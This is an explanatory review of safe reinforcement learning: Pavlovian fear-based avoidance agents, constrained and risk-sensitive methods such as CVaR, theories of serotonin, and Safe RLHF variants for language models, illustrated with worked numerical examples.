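Safe reinforcement learning usually sets explicit constraints and tries to prevent violations throughout training. Wang and Uchibe contrast this with their own approach, in which agents learn from failures. Before an agent's first collision, every punishment value it has learned from experience is zero, so the punishment learner cannot help it avoid that collision. Afterward, the worst-case forecast can raise the predicted punishment for nearby states, and a neural network may generalize this to places that look similar. The agent can then avoid a second collision.

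Learning from real damage may be acceptable for a small robot that bumps into walls, but not for one that has to fall down the stairs to learn about them. Training in a simulator avoids this damage, but the robot then learns only about the hazards the simulator includes.

A robot could also treat pain as information, by using nociception (the detection of stimuli that could cause damage) as an input. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter compared neural networks for robot movement with and without this input. The networks that received it made smaller errors, needed fewer actions and had less nociception. The usual form of punishment, a negative reward, could make performance worse on every measure they used. Such an input could also let a robot respond to a strained joint before anything breaks, whereas a penalty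 that arrives after the damage is too late to prevent it.

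## Can a learned fear response make exploration safer?

A robot that tries routes at random will eventually find the shortest one, but it may fall down the stairs first. If it keeps to familiar routes instead, it stays intact but may never reach the goal. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, call this the safety-efficiency trade-off. It is a special case of the older problem of choosing between exploring new actions and exploiting those already known to bring reward. In most work on that problem, later gains can make up for early losses, but a robot that breaks while exploring can't go on to make those gains.

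Unlike standard agents, animals have a Pavlovian tendency to withdraw from whatever predicts pain. This tendency can backfire, as when the rat freezes instead of pressing the lever, but it might be useful while an animal knows little about its surroundings. Mahajan, Tong, Lee and Seymour tested this idea in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, first with a simulated agent and then with people. Harm in their work means pain to the learner itself.

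### An ordinary learner with a reflex

Their agent, Pavlovian avoidance learning (PAL), has two learners. One is an ordinary Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. The other ignores rewards and learns only how much pain to expect from each state:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α × [ p + γ V_p(s′) − V_p(s) ]

Here p is the pain the agent has just received, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. This is temporal-difference learning with pain in place of reward. Unlike MaxPain's worst-case forecast, V_p reflects what the agent actually does, so it falls as the agent gets better at avoiding hazards.

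The agent also has a built-in set of withdrawal actions, such as moving away from a painful square. It scores its options like this:

Score of withdrawing = (1 − ω) × Q(s, withdraw) + ω × V_p(s)

Score of any other action = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a)

The weight ω (omega) runs from 0, which gives an ordinary Q-learner, to 1, which leaves only the reflex. The reflex is Pavlovian because the bonus for withdrawing depends on how much pain the agent expects in that state, not on whether withdrawing prevents it.

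Suppose the Q-learner values approaching 0.4 more than withdrawing, and the expected pain is 0.5. With ω at 0.2, approaching scores higher by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.22. With ω at 0.6, the difference is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.14, so the agent prefers to withdraw. The preference changes when ω passes about 0.44, even though both learners' estimates stay the same.

The agent chooses randomly but is more likely to pick actions with higher scores, and its choices become less random as training goes on. With the researchers' settings, when approaching scores 0.22 higher than the alternative, the agent approaches only slightly more than half the time in the first episode, but more than 99 percent of the time in the thousandth.

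### Setting the weight from surprise

The researchers compared fixed values of ω with a flexible one that depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. The flexible version keeps a running average, Ω (capital omega), of the size of the Q-learner's prediction errors:

Ω ← (1 − k) × Ω + k × |δ|

ω = c × Ω, up to a maximum of 1

The bars around δ mean that the sign of the error does not matter. An agent that is still learning makes large errors, so ω is high and the agent is cautious. As its predictions improve, ω falls and the Q-learner gains control of its actions. In the main simulation, k was 0.06 and c was 6.5.

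Because the rule ignores the sign of the error, good surprises raise ω too. Suppose Ω and all the value estimates are 0, and the agent steps on a square that causes 0.1 units of pain. The error has a size of 0.1, which raises ω to 0.04. If the agent instead reaches a goal worth 1, ω rises to 0.39. Finding the goal increases the weight on the fear response ten times as much as the injury does. Each step without a surprise shrinks ω by 6 percent, so it halves in about eleven steps.

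Ω also starts at 0 in the simulations, because the researchers had no principled way to choose another value. A new agent therefore has no extra caution until something surprises it.

*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes Ω as independent of state and action. A surprise in one corner of a maze therefore makes the agent more cautious everywhere. Mahajan and Seymour describe an earlier, more targeted method by Gehring and Precup (2013), which keeps a separate average prediction error for each action in each state and lowers the action's score in proportion to that error. That agent avoids the particular actions whose results it cannot predict, without a fear learner or a reflex.

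Shifting control between a reflex and a learner also has a precedent in psychology. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) proposed that the brain relies on whichever system predicts reward better. If rewards come regardless of what a person does, learning about actions has no advantage. In the paper's experiment, people had a stronger Pavlovian tendency to approach cues for reward when they had little control over the rewards.

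PAL applies a similar idea to fear, using unpredictability as a substitute for lack of control. But a shock that always arrives, whatever the agent does, is uncontrollable and perfectly predictable, so ω would fall towards 0. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish kinds of uncertainty, and that controllability may matter more than predictability.

### Results in the mazes

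In the main simulation, the agent had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each painful square gave a penalty of 0.1. Every move had a 10 percent chance of sending the agent sideways. The researchers ran each version of the agent ten times, with 1,000 episodes per run. They measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps.

Raising a fixed ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. The scoring rule helps explain this failure, because multiplying every Q value by 0.1 leaves the goal little influence on the agent's choices. An episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, so a wandering agent had more chances to slip onto a painful square.

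The flexible agent did best overall, with almost as little pain as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 and far fewer steps. Its weight was high early on and settled at about 0.42, because the random slips kept producing errors even after the agent had learned the maze. With that weight, approaching would lead by only 0.02 in the earlier example.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from changing ω over time. The only fixed weights tested in this maze were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a constant weight of about 0.4 might have done nearly as well. The researchers also tuned the flexible agent's settings but didn't search for the best fixed weight.

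Experiments in other mazes show how a constant fear response can steer an agent away from the better goal. In a T-shaped maze, a goal worth 0.1 lay to the left and one worth 1 lay to the right, beyond a painful area that carried a penalty of at least 0.5 to cross. After discounting, the right-hand goal was only slightly better, and an ordinary Q-learner visited both about equally often. With a stronger fixed fear response, the agent preferred the small, safe goal and learned less about the value of the path to the large one. Dayan and Huys's model of inhibition has the same drawback.

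In a maze with three routes, increasing the strength, ω, of a fixed fear response reduced pain until ω reached 0.7. Above that, the agent avoided painful squares so much that it took a very long time to find the goal, and its occasional slips onto them added up to more pain.

The flexible agent also adapted better than an agent with ω fixed at 0.5, which remained rigid when the researchers moved the goal halfway through training. In another test, they added an action that kept the agent still. With a constant fear response, the agent often stayed in a painful state instead of moving to the goal. The flexible agent overcame the response and finished the episodes.

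### What the agent needs in advance

These results depend on settings the researchers tuned separately for each maze. In the freezing test, for example, k was 0.001 instead of 0.06, so Ω changed sixty times more slowly, and c was 3 instead of 6.5. The researchers claim only that suitable settings exist for each maze, though they found that nearby settings also worked in the main maze. An engineer could search for such settings safely in a simulator, but searching with a real robot would cause many of the injuries the method is meant to prevent.

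The agent had also already learned its withdrawal actions in the same maze, through training in which it started from random squares and received only punishments. The pain totals cover only the 1,000 episodes that followed. A reviewer of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* pointed out, in comments eLife published with the paper, that an agent would have to encounter a lot of danger to learn such a reflex. The researchers replied that this training stands for evolution in animals. A robot's designer could specify the withdrawal actions by hand, but would need to know in advance which movements lead away from danger.

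Better settings probably can't eliminate the trade-off. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical work that found a similar trade-off in other cautious agents. In one result, stricter limits on harm made an agent learn about rewards more slowly. In another, an agent that was more sensitive to risk needed more experience to learn.

### Do people use a flexible fear response?

The researchers tested their model on 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and changed to one of four colours. The person then either reached out to touch it or pulled their hand back, and might receive a painful electric shock. The shocks depended on the colour:

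| Jellyfish | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touching usually avoids the shock | Same |
| 2 | Withdrawing usually avoids the shock | Same |
| 3 | Shock half the time, whatever the person does | Touching usually avoids the shock |
| 4 | Shock half the time, whatever the person does | Withdrawing usually avoids the shock |

The correct action led to a shock 20 percent of the time and the wrong one 80 percent. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with an expected 120 for choosing at random and 66 for always choosing correctly, so they learned a good deal but still made many mistakes.

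If people have a Pavlovian fear response, they should sometimes pull back from a jellyfish they ought to touch, and they should withdraw faster than they approach. Both effects should weaken in the second half, when the shocks become more predictable. The researchers measured all of these effects directly and found no significant result. The tendency to withdraw wrongly in the first half came closest to significance (p = 0.0504), but the predicted decline in that tendency was far from significant (p = 0.76). They considered these measures noisy because a person who withdraws out of fear looks the same as one who is trying an action at random.

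They then fitted four models to each person's choices, and to the choices and reaction times together. The scores below estimate how well each model would predict new data, and lower is better:

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a constant preference for one action | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With a fixed fear response as well | 7,948 | 12,296 |
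| With a flexible fear response instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The flexible model had the best score both times, but the largest improvement came from adding the constant preference, which for most people was a preference for touching the jellyfish. Adding a fixed fear response barely helped. Making it flexible improved the score for choices by 84 points over 6,720 choices, which raised the typical probability that the model gave to a person's actual choice only from 55.4 to 55.7 percent.

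The better fit is also limited as evidence because uncertainty only decreased over the trials. A model with a fading fear response might fit well simply because people got used to the shocks. The researchers say a stricter test would include jellyfish that become *less* predictable. The game also offered no reward other than avoiding a shock, so it did not test whether people balance safety against efficiency as the simulated agent does.

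### Would a larger penalty work as well?

eLife's editors judged the case for a flexible fear response convincing. One reviewer disagreed, arguing that an ordinary Q-learner with a larger penalty for pain would probably have produced the same results in the mazes. The researchers had not made that comparison. They accepted that a single learner with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly, and no longer argued that a separate fear system was necessary. They also accepted that an agent could explore cautiously by maximising conditional value at risk, which considers only its worst outcomes.

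However, a larger penalty and a fear response do not always have the same effect. Jellyfish 1 shocks the person 20 percent of the time if they touch it and 80 percent of the time if they withdraw. If a shock has a reward of −1, the expected reward is −0.2 for touching and −0.8 for withdrawing, a difference of 0.6. Doubling the penalty doubles the difference to 1.2, which makes it easier to choose the correct action, touching.

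A fear response instead favors withdrawing. With ω at 0.5, an agent that usually touches the jellyfish expects about 0.2 units of pain, so touching leads by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. An agent that usually withdraws expects 0.8 units, so withdrawing leads by 0.1, even though its Q-learner assigns touching the higher value. Withdrawing causes shocks, and the shocks strengthen the reflex to withdraw. With ω at 0.4, touching leads in both cases, so a flexible weight could break this cycle if it fell far enough.

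As with MaxPain, a large enough reward can outweigh the expected pain. When the expected pain is 0.5 and ω is 0.42, the agent approaches if the Q-learner's value for approaching exceeds its value for withdrawing by more than 0.36. The same reviewer warned that a large enough promised reward would lead such an agent to its death, and suggested pruning dangerous options at a fixed threshold instead. PAL can reduce the total pain from many small injuries but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal one.

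### Could serotonin control the fear response?

The researchers link their model to the brain mainly through the amygdala, where other studies have found activity that tracks the average size of recent prediction errors. They suggest that the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, might store the built-in withdrawal actions. They also cite evidence that stimulating part of the prefrontal cortex changes how strongly punishment suppresses behaviour. Their references include a study of the dorsal raphe nucleus in fear learning, but their equations don't include serotonin.

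The theory that serotonin holds back action when an animal expects punishment offers partial support. In Crockett's 2009 experiment, volunteers with depleted serotonin no longer slowed down when they expected punishment, but they still chose sensibly. PAL could describe this as a lower ω with the Q-learner intact.

But PAL's reflex produces a movement rather than inhibiting one. It should make people withdraw faster and approach more slowly. Withdrawals in the jellyfish game were slightly faster, but in Crockett's follow-up experiment the threat slowed every response. If serotonin suppresses panic, as Deakin and Graeff proposed, it might even weaken the response that PAL strengthens.

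Repeating the jellyfish game after tryptophan depletion could distinguish between these possibilities. If serotonin raises ω, depleted people should make fewer mistaken withdrawals, withdraw more slowly, and approach faster. If serotonin instead inhibits all action under threat, they should both withdraw and approach faster.

Serotonin may also be linked to the rule that sets ω, because the expected uncertainty that Grossman and colleagues linked to serotonin neurons is almost the same quantity as Ω. But they connected it to how fast mice learn in tasks without any threat of pain, not to fear. If the neurons instead follow recent rewards, as Harkin's analysis suggested, using their firing to set ω would make an agent most fearful when rewards were plentiful, whether or not it still had anything to learn about the danger.

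## Do existing methods for cautious agents already do this?

MaxPain and PAL both give up some reward to avoid punishment. Engineers working on safe reinforcement learning have other ways to do this, most of which aren't based on the brain. Mahajan, following a 2015 review led by García, sorts them into methods that change the agent's goal and methods that change how it explores. In most of these methods, harm means punishment to the agent itself, but in language model training it means harm to people.

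### A limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps separate totals for reward and for harm, which it calls cost. The agent has to solve this problem:

maximise E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ]

while keeping E[ c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + … ] ≤ d

Here c(t) is the cost at time t and d is a limit that the designer sets. Suppose a robot's fast route earns 10 points with an average of 0.3 collisions per trip, and its slow route earns 6 points with an average of 0.05. If the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per trip, the best policy is to take the fast route on one trip in five, which earns an average of 6.8 points per trip and meets the limit exactly.

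Engineers often find such policies with a Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), which sets the weight of the penalty. The agent maximises reward − λ × (cost − d). Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit, d, and lowers it when the cost is below. In the example, λ settles at about 16, where the two routes are equally attractive.

The constraint differs from a fixed exchange rate between reward and harm, such as κ in the shock experiment. With a fixed penalty of 20 per collision, the slow route scores 5 points and the fast route 4, so the robot takes the slow one. If the fast route's reward then rises to 100, the robot takes it every time. Under the constraint, λ rises to 376 and the robot still takes the fast route on only one trip in five, so the larger reward doesn't lead to more collisions on average.

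The limit applies to the average across trips, so it allows an occasional disaster if most trips go well. It also applies only to the finished policy. Early in training, λ may be too low, and the agent exceeds the limit until λ rises enough.

### The worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) deals with rare disasters by averaging only the worst outcomes:

CVaR_α(G) = E[ G, given that G is in the worst fraction α of outcomes ]

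G is the total discounted reward. Suppose a gamble has a 95 percent chance of earning 10 and a 5 percent chance of losing 100. Its mean is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so an ordinary agent prefers it to a sure 2. The worst tenth of its outcomes averages −45, because half of them lose 100 and half earn 10, so an agent with α at 0.1 takes the sure 2. It would accept the gamble only if α were above about 0.69, and with α at 1 it would be an ordinary agent.

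An older approach takes the mean outcome and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which measures how far outcomes spread around that mean. Mahajan points out that this penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. The gamble above has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of about 575. So does its mirror image, a 95 percent chance of losing 1 and a 5 percent chance of earning 109. This approach therefore scores the two equally, even though the worst tenth of outcomes averages −45 in the original gamble and −1 in its mirror image.

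When an agent makes a series of choices, the designer has to decide whether to apply α to the whole series or to each step. Suppose the agent faces the first gamble twice and considers the worst 5% of outcomes. If α applies to the whole series, those outcomes average −95.5, because two losses in a row are very unlikely. If α applies to each step, the agent assumes it will lose 100 both times and values the series at −200. Applying α at each step can therefore make an agent far too timid in a long task.

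CVaR also depends on knowing the probabilities. An agent that has played the gamble 20 times has a 36 percent chance of never having seen the loss. If it hasn't seen the loss and estimates CVaR from its own experience, it values the gamble at 10, as a reckless agent would.

### Expecting the wrong action

Pessimistic Q-learning changes what the agent assumes about its own future actions. In a version that Gaskett proposed in 2003, the value of the next state is:

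V(s) = (1 − β) × (highest Q in s) + β × (lowest Q in s)

When β (beta) is 0, this is ordinary Q-learning, and when β is 1, the agent assumes it will always take the worst action. In the earlier two-room example, β has the same effect as the robot's chance of taking the wrong exit, so the agent goes left once β passes about 0.03.

Gaskett's method came 14 years before MaxPain and contains MaxPain's main idea, a forecast that assumes bad future actions. Unlike Gaskett's method, MaxPain applies this idea only to punishment.

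A high β lowers the value of states even far from a hazard. Suppose a hazard worth −10 lies at the end of a corridor, and at every step the agent can leave for a safe place worth 0. An ordinary Q-learner values the whole corridor at 0, because it can always leave. With β at 0.5 and no discounting, the values are −5 one step from the hazard, −2.5 at two steps and −1.25 at three. Zorowitz and colleagues used this method in 2020 to model anxious people who avoid situations far from any real threat. Neuroscientists borrowed this safety method from engineers, as they did CVaR, which Shen and Dayan used to describe how boldly different mice explore a strange object.

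### Caution where data are scarce

Another form of pessimism concerns the agent's ignorance. A simple version subtracts a margin from each estimate:

cautious value = average outcome − k × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcomes, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and k sets the degree of caution. Suppose an action has averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 4, and k is 2. After 4 tries its cautious value is 1, and after 100 tries it is 4.2. Engineers use this kind of pessimism when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, because the agent can't check a doubtful estimate by trying the action. A related method, the robust Markov decision process, selects the policy with the best worst-case performance across all the models of the world that the designer thinks plausible.

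More data reduce this caution but not the caution that CVaR produces. After a million plays of the gamble, the margin for ignorance is almost zero, so the agent accepts. An agent that uses CVaR still refuses, because the chance of losing 100 is still 5 percent. An agent that should avoid both known and unknown dangers needs both methods.

### Serotonin as a weight on risk

One theory of serotonin already has the form of a risk-sensitive objective. Balasubramani, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2014), in *An extended reinforcement learning model of basal ganglia*, proposed that dopamine carries the prediction error and serotonin sets how much risk matters in a choice:

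U(s, a) = Q(s, a) − α × sign(Q(s, a)) × h(s, a)

The agent tends to choose the action with the highest utility, U. The risk, h, is a running estimate of the average squared prediction error, which approaches the variance when the outcome is immediate. The parameter α stands for the level of serotonin. The sign term is +1 if the action's value is positive and −1 if it is negative.

For gains, the formula makes the agent cautious. When α is 0.01, the gamble with a mean of 4.5 has a utility of 4.5 − 5.75 = −1.25, so the agent prefers a certain gain of 2.

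For losses, the sign term turns the penalty for risk into a bonus. Suppose the agent must choose between a certain loss of 5 and a 10 percent chance of losing 100. The gamble has a mean of −10 and a variance of 900, so its utility is −10 + 9 = −1, and the agent prefers it to the certain loss even though its average loss is twice as large. Raising serotonin strengthens this preference. Balasubramani and colleagues included the sign term because people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. This would be a serious defect in a harm-averse agent, which needs to be cautious when choosing between a small certain harm and a small chance of a large one.

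The model's main evidence on risk comes from an experiment in which monkeys chose between a fixed amount of juice and a variable one. Tryptophan depletion made them choose the variable amount more often. Balasubramani and colleagues report that their model reproduced this when they lowered α from 1.985 to 1.658, but the settings printed in the paper imply the opposite. The model subtracts a reference amount of 193.2 from every reward, with juice measured by how many milliseconds the valve stayed open. In all six pairs of options, the variable amount averages 140 or 150, so it counts as a loss, and the formula raises the value of a losing option for being risky. Once the values have settled, lowering α should therefore make the model choose the variable amount less often. The reference amount or the formula may contain a misprint. The paper's discussion also gives the risk term as the square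 root of h instead of h, but the direction of the effect is the same either way.

The model is also meant to unify other theories. Raising α made it choose a large delayed reward more often, much as a higher discount factor would, and lowering α reduced its errors in predicting punishment, as depletion did in people. But the researchers fitted α separately to each experiment, with values from 0.3 to almost 2, so these matches are weaker evidence than if one value had fit every experiment.

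Balasubramani and colleagues added the sign term to an older penalty on variance, which they credit to earlier work on decision making. An engineer should omit the sign term, which reduces the formula to the older penalty.

### The nearest match for each theory

The other theories of serotonin also have close relatives in engineering:

| Theory of serotonin | Nearest engineering method | Main difference |
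|---|---|---|
| Punishment signal | A separate cost learner with a limit on cost | The limit holds however large the reward is |
| Patience | The discount factor | None, since the theory took this setting from reinforcement learning |
| Behavioural inhibition | A default of not acting | The default applies whether or not there is a threat |
| Uncertainty | Pessimism where data are scarce | In mice, serotonin affected how fast they learned, and nobody tested whether it made them cautious |
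| Weight on risk | A penalty on variance | The theory reverses the penalty for losses |

A designer can make inaction the default with the KL penalty that Wang and Uchibe used to couple their two policies. If the default policy stays still 95 percent of the time and η is 1, an agent penalized for departing from that policy will move more than half the time only when the value of moving exceeds that of staying still by at least 2.9. This default resembles Soubrié's broad theory, in which serotonin suppresses action in general. To match Dayan and Huys's narrower theory, the designer would have to strengthen the default whenever the agent predicts punishment.

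### Reward and cost in language models

Reward and harm have been separated most visibly in language models, where harm means damage that the model's text does to people. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two responses they prefer. Engineers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Because a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, the helpfulness of an answer to a dangerous question can outweigh its harm.

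In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model, and the harm judgements trained a cost model that scores harmful responses as positive and harmless ones as negative. They then trained the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost under a limit, using a multiplier λ that changed during training.

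After three rounds of this training, with new adversarial prompts added in the second and third, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues compared the changing λ with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle ones also did worse than the changing λ. Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69 and 67 percent) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 percent).

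Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless, but they could not guarantee this, so their method limited the average cost instead. As with any limit on an average, harmless responses can offset a harmful one. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0.

Two successors replaced the average with more cautious measures. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduced HC-RLHF, which adds a margin for ignorance. After training, the program measures cost on prompts it has set aside and calculates an upper bound:

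upper bound = average cost + t × s / √n

The number t depends on the chosen confidence and is about 1.3 for 90 percent. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 5. With 100 test prompts the bound is about +0.15, so the model fails. With 1,000 prompts the bound is about −0.3, so it passes. If a model fails, the program returns "No Solution Found" and people decide what to do, such as keep using the original model. The program therefore defaults to not acting when it lacks evidence that the model is safe, rather than when it predicts harm.

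In 30 trials with a small language model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. In one trial at each of five cost limits, it met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the responses of one HC-RLHF model with Safe RLHF's on 100 prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF responses less harmful on 46 percent and more harmful on 29 percent, and more helpful on 55 percent and less helpful on 30 percent. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but people trying to misuse a model will deliberately write prompts that don't.

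*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. The designer chooses how much weight each part of the distribution gets. One option, CVaR, counts only the highest costs. The cost model classified 97 percent of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but its worst responses had lower costs, which is the tradeoff CVaR should produce. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF. Two other versions produced no more safe responses than Safe RLHF. Weighting all costs equally gave 92 percent, and concentrating on a single point in the distribution gave 88 percent.

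These percentages come from the same cost model used to train the systems, so they may make all of them look better than they are. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the CVaR version won 29 percent of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 25 percent and tied the rest. That difference is well within the variation between training runs.

Every such limit depends on how accurately the cost model scores harm. Dai and colleagues found that their cost model agreed with people's rankings of pairs of responses between 70 and 76 percent of the time. A proof that the average score stays below a limit therefore gives little assurance about harms that the cost model fails to detect.

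Other recent work keeps the separation but implements it differently. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, doesn't need a penalty that changes during training. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the method swaps the labels so that the safe response is always marked as preferred. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates its answer. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team released.

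Helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict less than speed and safety do in a robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a language model trained only for helpfulness, with no cost model, was more harmless than the model it started from in 60.7 percent of comparisons. Safe RLHF reached 76.5 percent, and the paper's own method, which corrects how the cost model represents extreme costs, reached 82.1 percent. Both also beat the helpfulness-only model on helpfulness.

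The idea behind these systems came from constrained optimisation. Dai and colleagues took their objective from a 2017 paper on risk-constrained reinforcement learning by Chow and colleagues, and cite Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also traces the method to Chow and Altman. Like the theory of opponency, these systems use one signal for good outcomes and another for bad ones, but the resemblance seems to be a coincidence, or at most a case of researchers in two fields meeting the same problem.

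### Caution that fades with learning

Engineers had already built agents whose caution fades as they learn, as PAL's does. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, defined the controllability of an action as the average size of its prediction errors, with a minus sign:

C(s, a) = −E[ |δ| ]

The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + ω × C(s, a). Suppose one action has a Q value of 5 and an average error of 4, and another has a Q value of 4 and an average error of 0.5. With ω at 0.5, the scores are 3 and 3.75, so the agent picks the more predictable action. If learning reduces the first action's average error to 1, its score rises to 4.5, and the agent switches to it. The agent's caution has faded because the errors shrank, even though the designer has not changed ω.

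Gehring and Precup added slippery patches to a grid world. Each step on a patch earned a random reward between −12 and 10. The average was −1, the same as on any other square, so an ordinary agent had no lasting reason to avoid the patches. The cautious agent learned to identify them, and it learned faster than the ordinary agent, with less variable results, partly because it spent less time collecting noisy data.

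Gehring and Precup also tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in random winds, where a single bad action can cause a crash. Over 50 runs of each version, both cautious agents learned to stay in the air significantly better than an ordinary agent. With a very high ω of 50, the agent improved quickly at first, but then explored too little and ended with a worse policy than it could have found. They suggested lowering ω over time, and PAL's flexible ω was later designed to do this.

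Gehring and Precup's agent updates its estimate for an action only when it tries that action, so it may keep avoiding an action that a few more tries would show to be safe. PAL has a single measure of surprise, so learning about one corner of a maze makes the agent bolder everywhere. Neither method makes an agent careful about an action it has never tried, because there are no errors to average. The margin for scarce data does, because it is largest when n is small.

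Prediction errors can also be used to encourage exploration instead of caution. Gehring and Precup note that a designer could reverse the sign and reward the agent for seeking unpredictable places, as many methods for curious agents do. So even if serotonin neurons signal uncertainty, an engineer couldn't tell from that alone whether the agent should approach uncertain places or avoid them.

### Learning more from disappointment

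Grossman and colleagues' work on mice suggests a different use for uncertainty, which is to control how fast an animal learns from outcomes that are worse than expected. Part of this also exists in engineering. In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed giving positive and negative prediction errors different weights. Suppose an agent learns three times as fast from disappointments as from good surprises. Its estimate of the 95–5 gamble then settles around −5 instead of 4.5:

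0.95 × (10 − V) = 3 × 0.05 × (V + 100), so V = −5

The agent refuses the gamble without calculating the variance or the worst tenth of its possible outcomes. Mahajan describes a 2012 brain-imaging study by Niv and colleagues in which people who avoided risk also learned more from negative prediction errors than from positive ones.

Mihatsch and Neuneier's method keeps the ratio fixed, whereas the mice learned fastest from failures that followed reliable rewards. An agent that learned like the mice would react quickly to a collision on a route that had always been safe. It might react too slowly where harm had always been common but irregular, a drawback that a fixed ratio does not have. Grossman and colleagues' model is a specific proposal for when to change the ratio, which engineers could test.

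### No direct comparison

No published experiment seems to compare MaxPain or PAL on the same task with a constrained agent, an agent that uses CVaR, or one that uses Gehring and Precup's method. Mahajan compares PAL with several of these methods, but only conceptually. He interprets PAL's fear system as a soft constraint, because one part of the agent seeks reward while another weakly limits the total pain.

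The similarity is limited, because PAL's ω falls once pain is predictable, while a constrained agent's λ keeps rising as long as harm exceeds the limit. If a robot's most rewarding route gave it the same painful jolt on every trip, PAL would learn to tolerate the jolts, but a constrained agent would take the route less often if they exceeded its limit. A maze with predictable pain above a set limit would therefore distinguish the two methods, but none of the mazes used to test PAL set such a limit.

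## Where have analogies with serotonin misled the design of agents?

Theories of serotonin link it to punishment, patience, inhibition and caution, so a designer who builds one of these into an agent may wrongly expect the others to come with it. Experiments have shown some of the failures this could cause, mostly in agents designed without serotonin in mind, while other failures are only predicted. Harm here means damage to the agent in some cases and to people or property in others.

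### Patience is not caution

In Doya's proposal, serotonin sets the discount factor, γ, so raising γ might seem a good way to make an agent more careful. Whether it works depends on which comes first, the gain or the harm. Suppose an agent can accept or refuse each of two offers, and its feedback counts the harm as a punishment:

| Offer | Value when γ is 0.9 | Value when γ is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
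| Gain of 10 now, harm of 100 fifty steps later | +9.5 (accept) | −50.5 (refuse) |
| Harm of 10 now, gain of 100 fifty steps later | −9.5 (refuse) | +50.5 (accept) |

These results follow from the definition of value, so they hold for any agent that discounts the future. Over fifty steps, discounting reduces an outcome's value to 0.5 percent of the original when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but only to 61 percent when γ is 0.99. The more patient agent therefore refuses a quick gain that ends in disaster, but it also accepts an immediate harm for a later gain. If that harm is an injury to a bystander, the impatient agent is safer.

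### A robot with a serotonin setting

Xing, Zou and Krichmar (2019), in *Neuromodulated Patience for Robot and Self-Driving Vehicle Navigation*, gave a real robot a setting named after serotonin. A smartphone steered the six-wheeled robot between waypoints 50 to 60 metres apart in a park. If the robot ran out of patience, it skipped the waypoint it was looking for and headed for a random later one.

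The robot's serotonin setting came from Miyazaki and colleagues' confidence model of waiting mice. The robot estimated its chance of still reaching the waypoint, starting at 50 percent for low serotonin and 95 percent for high. In six trials at each level, the robot skipped nine waypoints at low serotonin and two at high. It searched for an average of 68 seconds before skipping at low serotonin and 97 seconds at high.

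These times follow almost directly from the model. The researchers assumed that reaching a waypoint takes about 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20. By Bayes' rule, the robot's estimate then falls to 6 percent after about 70 seconds if it starts at 50 percent, and after about 94 seconds if it starts at 95 percent. The trials showed that the program worked outdoors, but a simple timer set to 70 or 94 seconds would have had much the same effect. Xing and colleagues did not compare the two, and they say they were not trying to beat a benchmark.

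The second park was hilly, with unreliable GPS. Even with serotonin set high, the robot gave up on a waypoint after about 98 seconds in all four trials and took a shortcut. In another trial, the robot also used a program that had learned to follow the path from camera images, and it reached every waypoint. That trip took 6 minutes 40 seconds, compared with an average of 6 minutes 1 second with shortcuts. Better navigation seems to have helped where more patience did not, although one trial is little evidence.

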